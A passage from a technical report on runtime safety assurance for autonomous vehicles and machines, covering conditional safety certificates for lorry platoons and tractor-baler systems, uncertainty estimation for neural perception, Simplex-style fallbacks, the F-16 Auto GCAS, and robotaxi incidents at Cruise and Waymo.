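| 3. Follower's demands | 2 km/h: true; 4 km/h: true | The same |
| 4. Follower's evidence | Below 100 ms: true; below 300 ms: true; own speed: true | Below 100 ms: false; below 300 ms: true; own speed: true |
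| 5. Follower's guarantee | Full platooning | Reduced platooning |

The leader's stricter guarantee also satisfies the weaker demand, so reduced platooning remains available. Dynamic risk control then lengthens the gap from 25 m to 33 m. If the delay reaches 300 ms, platooning ends. In the original certificate, both kinds of platooning require a delay below 300 ms, so a bad link ends platooning altogether instead of reducing it.

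### Internal faults and the edge of the ODD

The same rules cover faults inside a machine. In an example from Reich and colleagues, a leader's wheel sensors fail. The leader can then guarantee only 4 km/h, so the follower switches to reduced platooning even though nothing in the follower has changed. Engineers could add other conditions, including the current quality of a camera's perception if the system can measure it.

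The operational design domain is another condition the machine can monitor, provided that engineers have defined it explicitly. For BMW's traffic-jam system, the rule might be:

automated driving = on a motorway AND speed at most 60 km/h AND no rain AND no construction site

A map, a speedometer and a rain sensor can supply the first three values. The fourth depends on a very recent map or on perception, which may have failed in the Waymo cars that entered closed lanes. If a monitor returns no value, the rule should treat that monitor's condition as false.

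The car must also detect early enough that it is about to leave its ODD. To give the driver ten seconds to take over at 60 km/h, the last condition should be that there is no construction site within about 170 m. Rain may start without warning, so the system has to remain safe in rain for at least ten seconds, even though rain is outside its ODD.

### A baler that drives the tractor

A tractor pulls a round baler, which picks up a row of cut straw or hay, called a swath, and rolls it into bales. With Tractor Implement Management (TIM), the baler's computer can control the tractor. In Schneider and colleagues' example in *WAP*, the baler steers the tractor along the swath and sets its speed. An optional scanner on the front of the tractor measures where the swath lies and how thick it is. When a bale reaches the chosen size, the tractor stops, the baler ejects the bale and the operator restarts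 the process.

The example assumes the manufacturers have agreed that the company that makes the controlling application, here the baler's manufacturer, is responsible for the combination. This company analyses the hazards of all the connected machines together, without knowing which tractor a farmer will use. The hazards include the tractor accelerating or steering by itself during baling, or moving off by itself from a standstill.

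A tractor that moves off by itself can kill a bystander who has no chance to react. ISO 25119, the safety standard for agricultural machinery, rates such hazards with agricultural performance levels (AgPL), of which d is stricter than c. Near housing, the manufacturer assumes bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10% of the operating time, which requires AgPL d. In remote fields, it assumes 0.1 to 1%, and AgPL c is enough.

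The manufacturer deals with causes inside the baler by ordinary safety engineering. For causes in the tractor, it can either design the baler to detect and tolerate the tractor's errors or demand a guarantee from the tractor. A simplified certificate for the baler could look like this:

| Baler's guarantee | Demand: tractor does not move off by itself | Evidence: location |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation anywhere | AgPL d | None |
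| Full automation in remote fields | AgPL c | GPS and map show a remote field |
| Basic functions, without automatic steering or starting from a standstill | None | None |

The location check must itself be safe, because an outdated map could allow full automation next to a new playground. Schneider and colleagues simply assume that engineers can make it safe.

When the farmer connects the machines and selects the baling application, the tractor and the scanner determine their guarantees and pass them to the baler, which then determines its own. With a tractor that offers only AgPL c, the farmer gets full automation in a remote field but just the basic functions near houses. The manufacturer has set the demands and rules beforehand, so only the partner's guarantees, the equipment and the location are unknown until the machines connect.

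### Deriving the certificates from design-time models

Engineers still have to show that the rules in a certificate are right. Companies and universities in DEIS, an EU research project, developed Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs) for this purpose. A DDI is a modular, machine-readable safety case. It links each claim about a component to the argument behind it and to supporting models, such as hazard analyses and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. Engineers can then see which claims a design change affects. Suppliers can generate a DDI from data in their existing tools and, according to DEIS's *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities*, hide everything that the company assembling the system does not need. A ConSert contains less than a DDI because it includes only the guarantees, conditions and rules that the machine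 evaluates while running.

Reich and colleagues derived certificates in this way for a platoon of two lorries, with a human driving the first. They defined the hazard as a gap shorter than the RSS distance. Their fault-tree analysis led to five requirements. The system must not underestimate the follower's reaction, acceleration or braking distance, overestimate the leader's braking distance, or let the real gap fall below the calculated one.

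For each quantity in these calculations, engineers can either assume a worst-case value or measure the actual value with a monitor. They might assume that the leader never brakes harder than 9.81 m/s², if they can justify that limit from physics. A monitor used instead has to meet the integrity level of the hazard, in this case ASIL D.

The next decision is how to divide responsibilities between the lorries. Reich and colleagues made the follower responsible for safety because only the follower can bring the platoon to a safe state when the radio fails. The leader supplies its own speed because its internal sensors measure it better than the follower could from behind. Based on earlier projects, they recommend dividing the work so that the machines need as few services and guarantees from each other as possible, since the manufacturers have to agree on every one.

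The study shows that engineers can follow these steps from a hazard analysis to a certificate, but it does not measure following distances, fuel savings or failures. *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems*, by Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues, evaluated DDIs by having companies in the project score their own systems from 0 to 1. For its truck platoon at runtime, the engineering company AVL scored reliability at 0.43 without DDIs and 0.99 with them, and security at 0.50 without and 0.63 with.

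These scores are weak evidence, because they rest on the judgement of experts at companies that took part in the project. In the design-time part of the same evaluation, AVL gave its platoon a reliability of 0.66 without DDIs. With that baseline, the runtime gain would be 0.33 instead of 0.56.

### What the Boolean rules leave out

A ConSert covers only the variants its engineers foresaw. If the radio delay rises to 310 ms, the follower stops platooning, although a gap about 35 cm longer than in reduced platooning would make up for the extra 10 ms. Engineers can add variants, but each needs its own argument and review.

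The rules also discard information about how certain each condition is. Full platooning depends on four pieces of evidence: the leader's wheel sensors, its engine estimate, the radio delay and the follower's own speed measurement. If each monitor wrongly reports "true" on one trip in 1,000, and the errors are independent, at least one is wrong on about one trip in 250. The result is still "full platooning", just as it would be if each monitor were wrong only once in a million trips. Integrity levels reduce this problem by requiring engineers to make such errors rare.

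Schneider and colleagues (2024) suggest that DCA could calculate with probabilities, and the DEIS partners explored Bayesian networks for monitoring. These probabilities would need the same kind of calibration as risk estimates, which is very difficult for rare failures. For the machine with final responsibility, simple rules that a reviewer can check line by line are probably worth the lost performance.

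### Shared definitions and trust between manufacturers

Both manufacturers also have to mean the same thing by "at most 2 km/h too high". Suppose the leader reports its average speed over the last second, while the follower's engineers assumed it would report its current speed. The two values are the same at a steady speed, but when the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower most needs an accurate figure, the average is 4 m/s (14 km/h) too high.

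*Dynamic Safety Certification for Collaborative Embedded Systems at Runtime* (Möhrle, 2020) reports that manufacturers and suppliers describe the surroundings of their machines in different ways. *WAP* therefore calls for each industry to standardise the types of service and safety property before anyone writes a certificate. Partners in ENSEMBLE, an EU project on truck platooning, developed a communication protocol and contributed to ISO and ETSI documents. Agreeing on safety guarantees is probably harder than agreeing on messages, because a guarantee commits a manufacturer to a claim about its own product.

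Even with shared definitions, the follower relies on the leader's claims. Suppose a workshop has fitted the leader with tyres slightly smaller than its computer assumes, so it reports 94 km/h when it is doing 90. The wheel sensors and the engine estimate both use the assumed tyre size, so they agree, and the leader guarantees that its reported speed is accurate to within 2 km/h. The follower's computer evaluates every rule correctly and still keeps too short a gap. In a longer chain, the error would pass upward through each machine's guarantee to the machine responsible for the whole.

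A digital signature confirms who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it, but not that the claim is true or that the lorry still has the right tyres. The DDI format lets engineers record how far they trust an issuer, but someone has to decide how much trust is enough.

The follower can check some of the leader's claims itself. It can calculate the leader's speed from its own speed and its radar's measurement of how quickly the gap is changing. But the follower cannot check how hard the leader can brake until the leader brakes that hard, so it needs the leader's guarantee or a worst-case assumption.

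A person can do the checking when there is time. Möhrle describes factories that rearrange their machines for each product, where a health and safety engineer is legally responsible for approving the result. Software combines the machines' safety cases, and the engineer looks for gaps, such as a machine description that omits the hazard zone. Such a review would take too long for lorries that meet on a motorway.

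### What is in commercial use

As of October 2026, ConSerts do not appear to be in commercial use, though a manufacturer could be using them without publicising it. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* advertises methods, tools and software libraries but names no product that contains them. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction for practitioners, the approach has so far been accessible mainly through scientific publications.

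For platooning, weak demand may be part of the reason. According to the ENSEMBLE results on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, fleet owners have a direct business case only for autonomous platooning, mainly because of its expected effect on driver costs. Systems that support a driver would benefit society more than the companies that pay for them.

TIM, by contrast, is on sale. In 2015, it worked only with particular pairs of tractor and implement that their manufacturers had analysed together. Now a machine that passes a conformance test receives a digital certificate, according to *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* from AEF, the agricultural industry's electronics foundation. When a tractor and a baler first connect, they check each other's certificates and exchange a key, which they check again at every start. The certificates establish identity and compatibility but contain no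 conditional safety guarantees. AEF leaves responsibility for safety entirely to the manufacturers.

Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020) lists SDF, Krone and Kubota among the first companies with certified machines. Their balers could stop the tractor when a bale was finished, open the tailgate and vary the speed along an uneven swath. Legislation at the time did not allow them to start the tractor moving again. In that respect, every baler had to work at the lowest level in the *WAP* example, even in an empty field with a tractor that could have given stronger guarantees.

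## Measuring the uncertainty of learned perception during operation

A conditional safety certificate can include the quality of a camera's perception only if the car can measure that quality while driving. Detecting that a neural network has just misread a sign or overlooked a pedestrian is much harder than measuring a radio delay, which is easy, because the car has no correct answer to compare the network's output with. Engineers therefore estimate the network's uncertainty, which here means the probability of a particular error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

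### Why the network's own score is not enough

A network that recognises traffic signs gives a score to each type of sign it was trained on, and the scores add up to 100%. Training fits these scores only to the training images, so a score of 99% does not guarantee a 1% error rate on real roads. The scores also add up to 100% when the camera is pointing at a type of sign that was not in the training data, so one of the trained types can still score highly.

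Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues add in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) that the network learns its answers and its scores from the same data, so noise or bias in that data affects both. If nearly all the snow-covered signs in the training images were speed limits, the network might read a snow-covered stop sign as a speed limit and give that reading a high score.

Designers can also train several networks and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty, or use a network whose internal weights are probability distributions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) reports that both methods need a lot of computation and generally give no statistical guarantee.

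### Estimating the error rate from outside

The uncertainty wrapper, developed at Fraunhofer IESE, leaves the network unchanged and estimates its error rate separately. It covers three sources of uncertainty. The first is model fit, since even a good network sometimes misreads a clear image. The second is input quality, because rain, darkness or a dirty lens make errors more likely. The third is use outside the intended scope, such as when a car whose network was trained on German signs crosses into France.

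For input quality, engineers list the factors that might matter and choose a way to measure each, such as a rain sensor. An algorithm then uses images with known answers to build a decision tree, a series of questions like "Is it raining?" or "Is the pedestrian more than 15 m away?". It chooses the questions that best separate the images the network got right from those it got wrong. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which stands for one combination of conditions.

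The engineers then run the network on fresh images that represent its intended use. They count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper bound on that leaf's error rate. This bound also covers errors due to model fit. While driving, the car measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and looks up its bound.

Scope needs a separate check, for instance of the GPS position, which gives a probability p that the car is using the network outside its scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume that the network always fails there:

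uncertainty ≤ leaf bound × (1 − p) + p

With a leaf bound of 0.7% and p = 1%, the total is 1.7%. The same answer from the network can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* gives an example in which the reading "speed limit 50" has an error probability below 0.2%, below 1.7% or only below 100%, depending on the input.

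Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) reports that results on measuring the uncertainty of AI went into DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification that is now the basis for an international standard.

One weakness of the tree is its sharp boundaries. If it splits at 15 m, pedestrians at 14.9 m and 15.1 m may get very different bounds, although the images hardly differ. Gerber and colleagues tried five alternatives on simulated pedestrians up to 25 m away. All five smoothed the transitions, and a random forest, which averages many trees, was the most promising. But the alternatives were slower and harder to interpret. In some, every leaf can contribute to an estimate, so a reviewer may have to consider 256 leaves to understand one estimate from a tree with eight levels.

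### How many images a bound needs

If the network makes no mistake on n images in a leaf, Kalra and Paddock's formula for road miles, solved for the error rate, gives the upper bound u at confidence C:

u = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

| Error-free images in the leaf | Upper bound on the error rate, at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.069% |
| 690,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

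Engineers would need about 177 million images without an error to reach the last row in each of 256 leaves. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) points out that conditions with a large effect on accuracy may be rare in a representative sample. If one image in 1,000 shows heavy snow at night, collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million images of ordinary driving, unless the team deliberately seeks out those conditions.

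The images also have to be independent. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a wrapper on photographs of German traffic signs to which they had added rain, haze, dirt and other defects. Their lowest bound was 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. They calibrated the wrapper with 109,760 images, but these came from only 392 approaches to a sign, each with 28 settings and ten frames per setting. If a branch hides half of the sign, all 280 images from that approach share the problem. Using one image from each approach would give a bound of 1.7%, even if none of them produced an error.

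A leaf can contain errors and still meet its target. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a car may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, and engineers have to show this with 99.99% confidence. To reach that confidence in a test with 100,000 images, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs, although 0.2% of the images would be 200. If the car uses the network outside its scope 0.05% of the time, the limit within the scope falls to 0.15%, which allows only about 105 misses in the same test.

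Monitoring can make such a target achievable, because only misses without a warning count toward it. If a network missed 1% of stop signs and the monitor flagged nine in ten of those misses, the remaining 0.1% would meet the target. But engineers would need the same kind of test to show that the monitor flags nine in ten.

### Combining successive frames

A car takes many images of a sign as it approaches. Groß and colleagues had the system use the majority answer across the frames so far, which reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average. By the tenth frame, the error rate was 3.69%, partly because the sign looks larger up close.

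Combining the uncertainties is harder. Suppose a model gives the same answer for three successive frames, each with a 10% chance of error. If the errors were independent, all three answers would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But fog that causes an error in the first frame will probably cause the same error in the next two, and the combined uncertainty then stays close to 10%.

Groß and colleagues compared several rules for combining the estimates. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

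| Rule for the combined uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the uncertainties of all frames | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Add the history of the frames to the decision tree | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplication was about 30 times as overconfident as the next worst rule, and its estimates were too optimistic at almost every level of certainty. Taking the highest value was safe but would often slow the car for no reason.

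The last rule gives the tree extra factors to split on, such as the share of frames that agree with the majority. With this rule, the wrapper could guarantee the bound of 0.72% in 65.9% of cases. Nearly twice as many cases reached the lowest bound as with single frames, and that bound was less than half as high. This matters because, as Schneider and colleagues warn, single-frame uncertainty is often so high that a system would take precautions too often. A bound of 0.72% still allows about one wrong reading in 140.

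### Comparing current images with the training data

SafeML is a family of methods that compare recent inputs with the training data without access to the network's inner workings. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, can compare the brightness of images, for example. For each brightness level, the software calculates the share of training images that are darker and the share of recent images that are darker. The distance is the largest difference between the two shares at any brightness level. If 20% of the training images are darker than a certain level but 60% of the recent ones are, the distance is at least 0.4.

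The software has to collect a batch of images before the distance is informative. Engineers choose a batch size at which the test accepts inputs that the network classified correctly and rejects those it got wrong. For artificial driving data, Farhad and colleagues report a batch size of 120 with one statistical method and 140 with another. At ten images a second, collecting 140 images takes 14 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 420 m.

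A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. If nothing has changed since training, the distance for a batch of 140 independent images exceeds 0.115 by chance 5% of the time, and 0.165 only 0.1% of the time. The lower threshold therefore causes about 13 false alarms an hour and the higher one about one every four hours. But with the higher threshold, the car would miss real fog that produces a distance of 0.14. Successive camera images resemble each other, so the true false alarm rates would be higher.

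Farhad and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no verdict with a continuous estimate of the network's error rate. They added increasing numbers of corrupted images to batches of ordinary ones, measured the distance and the error rate for each batch, and fitted a curve relating the two. Fraunhofer IESE describes a version built from 1,500 batches of 50 images. With a continuous estimate, a car can apply a stricter limit on estimated error near a school than on a motorway.

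A batch reveals gradual changes, such as thickening fog or an ageing camera, but a strange object in one image can shift the shares by at most 1/140, or 0.7%. Out-of-distribution detectors check each image separately, for instance by comparing the activity in one of the network's last layers with its activity during training. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* used such detectors on a remote-controlled model car and in the CARLA simulator to help estimate the current risk and choose a response.

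If unfamiliar images are rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false. For example, if it flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 54 is genuine. A network can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that looks ordinary.

*Centaur* (2025) measured how well uncertainty predicts the failures of a network that plans a car's path. One measure, based on how much two probability distributions differ, flagged 41.3% of the frames in which the planner failed and classified 68.3% of all frames correctly. If one frame in ten was a failure, this measure must have raised false alarms in about 29% of the other frames, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 90% of the time. *Centaur* found two other measures better and used those in its main experiments.

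The same work tested switching a car to a fallback when uncertainty is high. Safety scores improved, but the overall driving score fell notably whichever uncertainty measure triggered the switch. *Centaur* instead adjusts the planning network to the current scene while driving, which made the car safer without losing much progress. However, the adjusted network is no longer the one that engineers tested, which creates a different difficulty for a safety argument.

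### Using the estimate only once

According to Schneider and colleagues, high uncertainty can lower the capability that DCA reports or raise the risk that DRA estimates. If it does both, the system counts the same uncertainty twice.

Suppose a car drives into fog on a wet road. It reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². In tests in such fog, its camera reliably detected pedestrians up to 40 m away, so DCA reports a range of 40 m and the car can drive at 16 m/s (58 km/h). If DRA also halves the range because of the fog, the car must be able to stop within 20 m and slows to 11 m/s (39 km/h). Halving the range adds no protection against anything the tests found.

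To avoid this, engineers might use uncertainty about detection only in DCA, and uncertainty about what a detected person will do only in DRA. This division does not fit every case. If the camera detects an object but the system cannot classify it as a child or a bollard, the uncertainty concerns perception but also affects the prediction of what the object will do.

For a self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a Bayesian network that combines the object detector's uncertainty with conditions from the hazard analysis. They take its initial probabilities from the logic of a fault tree. They measure the detector's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts switched off and recording how much the answers vary. The Bayesian network also includes how well the training data covers the relevant scenarios and how thoroughly the team has tested the detector.

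Rain may be a separate condition in the network and also increase the variation in the detector's outputs, so the network counts it twice unless its probability tables account for this link. Experts also supply many of the initial probabilities, whereas the leaf bounds of an uncertainty wrapper come from counted errors.

The measure of data coverage also has a weakness. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate it as the share of the data that shows relevant scenarios, so adding irrelevant data lowers it. If 500 of 10,000 images show partly hidden pedestrians, the coverage is 5%. Adding 10,000 images of empty car parks halves it to 2.5%, although the detector has still learned from the same 500 images of partly hidden pedestrians.

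### Objects the network does not detect

If the network overlooks a pedestrian, its list of objects has no entry for that person, and so no confidence score that could reveal the error. On a clear day, the image may also closely resemble the training data. Kläs and colleagues define the dangerous failure in their stop-sign example as a missed sign without a warning.

An uncertainty wrapper helps with such misses to some extent because it does not depend on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. If tests in fog showed that the network misses 5% of pedestrians, the car can slow down in fog even when the network detects nothing. But if the bound on the miss rate in clear weather is 0.1%, the car drives normally, although one pedestrian in 1,000 may still go undetected, perhaps because he is carrying a large mirror. Engineers could add "carrying a large object" to the tree, but the car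 would have to detect the pedestrian before it could measure this factor. Engineers will also overlook some factors because, as Fränzle points out in *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?*, people only partly understand why object detection fails.

Fraunhofer IKS (2022) concludes that a system that cannot measure its own uncertainty needs external safeguards. The most powerful is a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a lidar, which can register an obstacle without recognising it. If the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss one pedestrian in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in fog so thick that the lidar fails as well, both will miss one in 10,000. The car also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree, because if it brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle,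 it will brake for spray and drifting leaves.

A map provides independent information about things that stay in place. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera does not detect one, the car can stop anyway. The car can also assign a higher probability to encountering pedestrians near a school. But maps do not show a person about to cross, and an outdated map omits new roadworks.

The car can also check whether its perception is consistent over time. A pedestrian who was 30 m ahead a tenth of a second ago cannot have left the road, so if she disappears from the list of detected objects, the car should assume that she is still there. This check works only if the network detected her at least once, because if it misses her in every frame, its output is the same as for an empty road. Groß and colleagues found that errors tend to persist from frame to frame because their causes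 change slowly.

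## Adjusting limits and switching to a fallback

Once a machine has estimated the risk of its situation and what it can currently guarantee, dynamic risk control (DRC) can respond in two ways. It can change a limit, such as the top speed, the following distance or the list of permitted manoeuvres, while the nominal function continues its task. It can also hand control to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have verified more thoroughly.

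The car that slowed down in the rain and the lorries that widened their gap when the radio link got worse only needed new limits. People can also change limits for a whole fleet, as Waymo did in May 2026 when it paused its freeway service. Changing limits reduces performance only slightly, but it works only if the nominal function applies the new limits. If a software bug stops the planner from applying a new speed limit, the system needs a second controller that can take over.

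### The last moment at which the fallback can help

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can prevent the crash. A rule that switches to the fallback only after a violation is therefore useless. The fallback has to take over while the car is still in a recoverable state, one from which the fallback can keep it safe from then on.

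The Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely during operation, uses this idea. An untrusted controller does the work, a verified controller stands by, and a decision module checks at fixed intervals which of them should be in control. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, give the exact rule. Let U be the unsafe states, R the recoverable states and η the time between checks. The untrusted controller may act for another interval only if

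Reach(within η) ∩ U = ∅ and Reach(at η) ⊆ R

The machine must not be able to reach an unsafe state before the next check, and the fallback must be able to recover from every state the machine could be in at that check. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, these checks keep it safe indefinitely, because either the check succeeds and the machine will still be recoverable at the next one, or it fails and the fallback takes over from a recoverable state.

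The proof does not depend on the untrusted controller, which can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change that controller without repeating the safety verification. This would ease the problem of software updates making earlier test miles less useful, at least for the hazards the rule covers. However, the fallback and the decision module must work correctly.

### A worked example

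Suppose a driverless yard vehicle is moving at v = 10 m/s towards a parked trailer. The fallback brakes at b = 5 m/s² without delay, the decision module checks every T = 0.5 seconds, and the nominal function might accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s² between checks. To let it continue, the distance to the trailer must be at least

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 ≈ 17.4 m

This is the RSS formula for a stationary leader, with the check interval in place of the reaction time.

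| What the decision module assumes | Distance below which the fallback takes over |
|---|---|
| Next check in 0.5 s, nominal function may accelerate | 17.4 m |
| Next check in 0.5 s, nominal function will hold its speed | 15.0 m |
| Next check in 0.1 s, nominal function may accelerate | 11.4 m |
| The fallback could start braking right now | 10.0 m |

The last rule is unsafe. If the vehicle is 12 m from the trailer, it can still stop, so the rule lets the nominal function continue. By the next check, half a second later, the vehicle may be 6.75 m away and moving at 11 m/s. The fallback then brakes fully, but the vehicle still hits the trailer at about 7 m/s.

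The first rule covers anything the nominal function could do. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly add such a margin, based on how fast the state can change and how long an interval lasts. Damare and colleagues instead evaluate the command the untrusted controller has just proposed, as in the second row. This restricts the nominal function less, but the system must then ensure that the vehicle carries out only that command.

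### From the equations to a real robot

The states a fallback can recover from depend on the surroundings as well as on the fallback itself. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) studied a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. Its fallback, a simple path-following controller, can recover from different positions depending on how sharply the path bends. The researchers therefore calculated a separate set of recoverable states for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the sets that apply. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, within a control interval of 50 ms.

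To test the switching, the researchers injected a fault that reversed the nominal controller's steering. In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, looking one interval ahead was enough, and the robot stayed within 0.98 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. They then repeated the test on circular paths in a more realistic simulator and with the actual robot.

| How far ahead the robot predicted | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot |
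|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one interval) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Looking further ahead compensated for this by making the fallback take over earlier, but the researchers found the necessary look-ahead time by trial and error, so the proof no longer covers it. Half a second seemed to be enough in simulation but was slightly too short on the real robot.

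In a final test on an urban track, a neural network trained on manual driving steered the robot, and the robot predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the fallback intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. These results are encouraging, but three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

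Aviation engineers call this family of methods runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with monitors and recovery functions that engineers can assure by established methods.

The best-known system of this kind, the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects the aircraft from its human pilot's mistakes. It uses satellite positioning and digital terrain maps to predict when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Activating earlier would interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose.

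Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, and at the third call Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

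The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

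These saves are much stronger evidence than a simulation, because in cases like the student's there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since the counts leave out flying hours, unnecessary activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, the type responsible for 75% of F-16 fatalities. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours of testing before its introduction. The US Navy now plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

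Auto GCAS has an easier task than a driverless car. The terrain is mapped and does not move, and pulling up is nearly always right because the sky above is usually empty. The Air Force has developed a second system to avoid collisions with other aircraft. Driverless cars have no single manoeuvre that suits almost every emergency.

### When stopping is the wrong fallback

For road vehicles, the usual fallback ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The controlled stop in BMW's traffic-jam system is one example. A vehicle might also pull over to the roadside, which takes longer and requires more working sensors but gets it out of traffic.

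A stopped vehicle may not be stable. Wolf's off-road vehicle, for example, brakes for an obstacle on a slope and begins to slide. A vehicle can stand still on a slope only if the friction coefficient of its tyres is at least the tangent of the slope's angle. For a 25° slope the tangent is 0.47, but loose ground might reduce the friction coefficient to 0.4. A vehicle climbing this slope at 5 m/s would then stop after 1.6 m under full braking and slide back down. With full traction on all wheels, it would travel 21 m uphill, perhaps far enough to get over the crest.

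In Simplex terms, a fallback that only brakes has no recoverable states on such a slope, however well engineers have verified its software. The vehicle would have to detect in advance that the ground is too steep and slippery to stop on, then either stay off it or have a different fallback ready. That fallback could be to hit the obstacle, as the expert drivers chose to do, but before release engineers would have to compare the harm from the impact with the harm from a rollover.

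On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco made the opposite mistake by moving when it should have stayed still. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a vehicle operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published in January 2024, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's November 2023 recall report to NHTSA identifies the same weakness. After some collisions, the software could make the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responds to such crashes.

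Pulling over was a sensible rule for the accident the software had identified, a minor side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash. But the rule depended on perception when perception was especially unreliable, because a person was too close to the car for its sensors to locate her properly.

The two errors also differ greatly in severity. If staying in the lane leads to a serious injury in 1 of 1,000 such collisions, and driving off with a person under the car always does, the car should move only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. Few perception systems could show that the probability is that low after a collision with a pedestrian, so the car should stay where it is by default until a person has checked underneath.

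### Asking a person for the answer

A car that cannot resolve an uncertainty with its own sensors can send images to a remote employee and ask. The employee's answer is runtime evidence, like a sensor reading or a partner's certificate. It can resolve questions that are difficult for software, such as whether a police officer's gesture means "go", but it takes much longer to arrive.

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 revealed a weakness of this approach. Traffic lights went out in large parts of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

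Such a queue can grow quickly. For example, if 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day with 10 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an employee.

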